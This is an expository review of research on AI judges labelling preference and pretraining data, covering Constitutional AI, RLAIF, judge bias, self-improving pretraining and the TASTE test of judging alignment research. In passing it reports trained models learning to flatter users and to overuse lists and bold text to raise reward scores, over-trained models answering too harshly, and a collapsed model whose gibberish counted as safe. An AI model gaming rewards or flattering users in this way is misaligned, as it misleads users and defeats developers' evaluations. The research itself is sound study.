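The first such study, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), aimed to train an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels about harm. The researchers, at the AI developer Anthropic, took a model trained with human feedback only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model criticised each answer according to one of 16 written principles, chosen at random, then rewrote it. After four such rounds per prompt, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

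The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts, and a judge compared each pair and chose the less harmful answer, again using a random principle. One principle was to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Bai and colleagues used the judge's probabilities for the two answers as the label. They added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a rater on both sets, and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

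Crowdworkers then held conversations in which two models answered every message, and picked the better answer. They rated the new models as significantly more harmless than models trained on human labels of both helpfulness and harm.

The final comparison doesn't show that a judge labels harm better than people do. The human labels came from an earlier project and tended to favour evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". Crowdworkers in the final comparison were told to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were harmless, so they judged the models trained on human labels by a different standard from the one used in training. Those models also began reinforcement learning from a plain pretrained model, while the others had already been trained on the harmless rewrites. On a separate measure of harmfulness alone, both kinds of model improved during training.

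Probabilities also worked much better as labels than bare verdicts. When the judge reasoned before answering, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, and the trained models gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got the best results by clamping those probabilities to between 40% and 60%. The Bradley–Terry loss for a 60% label is lowest when the rater's scores differ by only 0.41, but for a 100% label it keeps falling as the gap widens.

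Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a cleaner comparison. They took pairs of answers that humans had already labelled and had PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, label the same pairs. They showed it each pair in both orders and averaged its probabilities. They then trained one rater on each set of labels and used each rater to train PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model, by reinforcement learning. Human evaluators assessed the results without a model judge.

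| Task | What evaluators measured | Human labels | Judge labels | Judge's agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Preferred to the starting model | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| Helpful dialogue | Preferred to the starting model | 64% | 63% | 69% |
| Harmless dialogue | Answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% | 72% |

The differences on the first two tasks are within the margin of error. On the third, training on the judge's labels gave significantly better results, and training on either set of labels improved on the starting model's 64%. However, a refusal counts as harmless, so the third row doesn't show whether the answers were also useful.

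The judge disagreed with the human labels on more than a quarter of the dialogue pairs, yet models trained on its labels were as good as or better than those trained on the human labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the judge's preference probabilities and people's. By that definition the judge was biased about harm, but the bias may have helped. The human labels may also have been poor. Lee and colleagues took them from the same Anthropic project that had supplied human labels to Bai and colleagues, so faults in that project's labels could explain why judges did better in both studies.

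PaLM 2 XS, a much weaker judge, agreed with the human labels on only 62.7% of summary pairs, but evaluators still preferred the model trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time. The figure for the large judge was 71%, and the difference was not statistically significant. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two models on different sets of labels, and the model whose labels matched human labels more closely was significantly better. They warn that two models are too few for a firm conclusion. Training on judge and human labels together was no better than training on human labels alone.

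### What later comparisons found

According to *RLTHF*, a general-purpose model used as a judge labels easy pairs much as people do but often mislabels pairs where the right choice depends on finer distinctions. To correct these errors without having people label every pair, a developer can train a rater on the judge's labels and find the pairs where the rater's scores conflict with the label or barely separate the answers. The developer then reverses the labels that conflict most strongly and has people label the next most doubtful pairs. On one dataset of summaries and one of conversations, this method matched the accuracy of full human labelling with human labels for 6% to 7% of the data.

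In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), a language model scored each answer separately, and its scores agreed with human preferences on about 68% of 5,200 pairs. On the pairs where they disagreed, training on the model's scores gave better results on MT-Bench and Evol-Instruct than training on the human labels. Researchers usually have a language model grade these tests, so the advantage may partly reflect tendencies shared by the scoring model and the grading model.

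Comparing answers may not be the best way to collect these labels. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) had Llama-3.1-405B both grade and compare answers on 1,000 pairs from each of three datasets. Grades agreed with human preferences more often than comparisons did on summaries (79% against 73%), helpfulness (74% against 68%) and harmlessness (82% against 60%). The test is somewhat unfair to pairwise judgements, because it averages the judge's accuracy over the two answer orders instead of averaging its probabilities first. A judge with a strong bias towards the first answer scores near 50% by that method, even if its averaged probabilities usually favour the right answer. This could explain part of the large gap on harmlessness.

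Lee and colleagues also got good results from grades, by having PaLM 2 XS grade each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, with no rater in between. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from the model trained on the same judge's pairwise labels. This doesn't show that grades are better labels than comparisons, because direct grading also avoids a separate problem. A rater is trained on the starting model's answers, so it becomes less reliable as the model changes.

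### Judging continuations during pretraining

Preference training comes after a model has learned from trillions of tokens of mixed quality. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) use a judge during pretraining, a method they call Self-Improving Pretraining. They cut off a web document partway through and have the model in training write several versions of the next 128 tokens. A judge assesses these versions, sometimes alongside the original text or a rewrite by a stronger model. In the main experiments, DPO then makes the best version more likely relative to the worst.

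The judge compares continuations in pairs only for quality. It picks the more coherent of the two, or the more factual one if both are coherent. Sixteen continuations make 120 pairs, and each continuation's score is its share of wins. For safety, the judge labels each continuation safe or unsafe on its own. For factuality, it grades each one using the original text as a reference. Tan and colleagues combine the quality score with either the safety or the factuality judgement, so a gain in safety or factuality doesn't show the effect of pairwise labels alone. They also tried comparing every continuation with a single anchor to save computation, but the trained models were worse.

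The first experiments continued the training of a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. A run that rewarded safety raised the model's average safety score from 76.9 to 91.1, whereas ordinary training on the same web text lowered it to 75.5. A run that rewarded factuality raised the factuality score from 42.3 to 57.6. Rewarding one property did not produce the other, so a developer who wants both has to include both in the reward.

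Training from scratch shows the judge's contribution more clearly. The quality columns show how often a continuation beat one from the original Llama model.

| Training method | Quality, ordinary text | Quality, unsafe text | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1.3% | 2.4% | 85.2 |
| Rewritten text, no judge | 1.6% | 2.4% | 96.7 |
| Judge chooses between original and rewrite | 5.3% | 25.8% | 96.4 |
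| Judge chooses between the model's own text and a rewrite | 32.4% | 12.1% | 97.5 |

Rewriting produced nearly all of the gain in safety, and the judge mostly improved quality. The judge seems to have mattered more for safety in the continued-training experiments, since training on rewrites alone raised the score only to about 85.

A model can get a high safety score without behaving well. Tan and colleagues trained one model on its own output without a judge, and it collapsed into producing meaningless strings of words and symbols, which counted as safe.

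Some of the gains are also partly circular. GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in the quality and factuality training, and it also graded the tests of quality, factuality and safety. The quality run's 86.3% win rate over the starting model is therefore weak evidence. The safety run used a different judge in training, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but its test used the same question as its training. Tests with known answers provide stronger evidence. Factuality training raised the score on one version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 22.4 to 27.7. Quality training raised the average over eight standard tests from 47.6 to 50.8.

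### Documents labelled one at a time

Other researchers have labelled pretraining text for safety or conduct, and their experiments show that labels can affect alignment from the start of training. They assessed each text alone, so they didn't test pairwise labels.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) used automatic scorers, not human labellers, to rate training text for toxic language, personal information and badly formatted Python code. The most successful method kept all the text and marked each segment as good or bad. At test time, the researchers put the "good" mark in front of the prompt. The method reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of ten and worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback. A model trained on bad text that is marked as bad can apparently avoid producing such text better than a model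 trained without it.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combines a safety filter with rewritten web pages, examples of refusals and tags on harmful passages. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on general tests. These results are for all four methods together, so they don't show how much of the drop came from the labels alone.

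A document's portrayal of AI can also affect the trained model's alignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about misbehaving AI increased it.

General quality scores would not reflect this difference, because a well-written, informative story about an AI that deceives its developers could score highly for writing style and educational value. A developer who wants to influence the trained model's conduct therefore has to ask the judge about conduct, for example with the pairwise question "Which text shows an AI behaving better?" These experiments did not include this question.

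### Faults that pass into the trained model

A judge's slight preference for an irrelevant feature can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one flatters the user, and the judge picks the flattering one 57% of the time, a preference of about 0.3 in log-odds. If DPO training runs until the model fits the labels exactly, the log-odds of the flattering answer rise by $0.3/\beta$, where $\beta$ limits how far the model may move from its starting point. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the rise is 3, so training multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^3$, or about 20. A model that used to flatter in 10% of such cases would then do so in 69%. Real training usually stops earlier, but the calculation helps explain how a slight difference between the answers in each pair can produce the extreme use of headings that Geng and colleagues found.

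Bai and colleagues saw something similar when they trained for too long. Their models responded too harshly to harmful prompts, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help, as did using many principles instead of one.

Lee and colleagues found that models trained on either human or judge labels wrote longer answers. Evaluators may have liked the length itself, but the trained models still beat the starting model after a correction for length. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label brought a meaningful improvement after the same correction. Human labels, like judge labels, can therefore train a model to write longer answers, and a judge that agrees closely with people may reproduce their preference for length.

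In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), a reward model learned a strong preference for features such as lists and bold text even though biased examples made up less than 1% of its training data. Further training against that reward model then taught the language model to use those features to score higher.

The evidence on flattery is less direct. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. A judge's agreement with human annotators is therefore a poor safeguard against flattery, because the annotators may also favour it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the tendency can also pass into a model through neutral examples, so removing flattering topics from the data is not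 enough.

A trained model can also pick up a style that judges from a particular model family prefer. *Preference Leakage* (2025) trained small models on answers written by larger ones and had several judges compare the small models' answers. Judges tended to favour the small model that had learned from their own answers or from a related model's. The larger models wrote the training data rather than labelling it, so the experiment doesn't measure what a model learns from pairwise labels. It does show that a judge can rate another model's answers as better because they resemble those of the judge's own family.

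To look for faults inherited from the judge, a developer can train two models on the same pairs, one with human labels and one with the judge's, as Lee and colleagues did. Comparing the length and formatting of the two models' answers, and how often each accepts a user's false claim, would reveal faults specific to the judge but not those it shares with the human annotators. To detect the shared faults, the developer should use claims with known answers and run the same tests on the starting model.

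### Criteria that few people can judge

A developer who wanted to favour the best writing about alignment would need a judge that can assess the quality of alignment research. Most people can recognise an insult or a dangerous instruction, but far fewer can make this assessment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for experiments in AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience graded the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their grades. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals drawn from 50 of the 135. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and graded them at least two points apart.

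These are far pairs by the researchers' own standard, but the models did badly on them. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree 77% of the time. The other 18 models all scored within the range expected from guessing.

Changing the question format made little difference. Fable 5 scored 60% when it compared proposals and 58% when it graded them separately. More reasoning improved its accuracy on comparisons, which was only 48% at the lowest effort setting. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, although the scores average over both orders.

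The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that answered the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three correct answers.

An accuracy of 60% would be a serious problem for a developer even if the judge's errors were random. By the usual formula for label noise, the developer would need about seven times as many labels from the judge to match the precision of the experts' labels. But the judge's preference for proposals that answer the question neatly is systematic, and collecting more labels would only reinforce it. On this evidence, it would be unwise to use a judge's opinion of merit to select or rank alignment research for training.

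The test is too small to support a much stronger conclusion. With 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, and the true uncertainty is greater because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. If 19 models chose at random on every pair, the best of them would reach 60% about half the time. The models' scores are averaged over several versions of each question, which makes a score that high less likely to occur by chance, but small differences between models still mean very little.

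The experts' labels are uncertain too. Before discussion, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Some had misread a proposal, and others disagreed about how well a technique would work or how to weigh importance against feasibility. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models used few tokens and could not search the web. The researchers and the models might both reach different verdicts with more time.

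The proposals were also unusually alike, because one model wrote them all and several rounds of selection had removed the weaker ones. Alignment writing on the web ranges from careful papers to confused speculation, and a judge may be able to tell those apart even if it can't rank 50 competent proposals. TASTE also includes no training runs, so even a judge that matched the experts perfectly might select texts that don't improve a model's behaviour.
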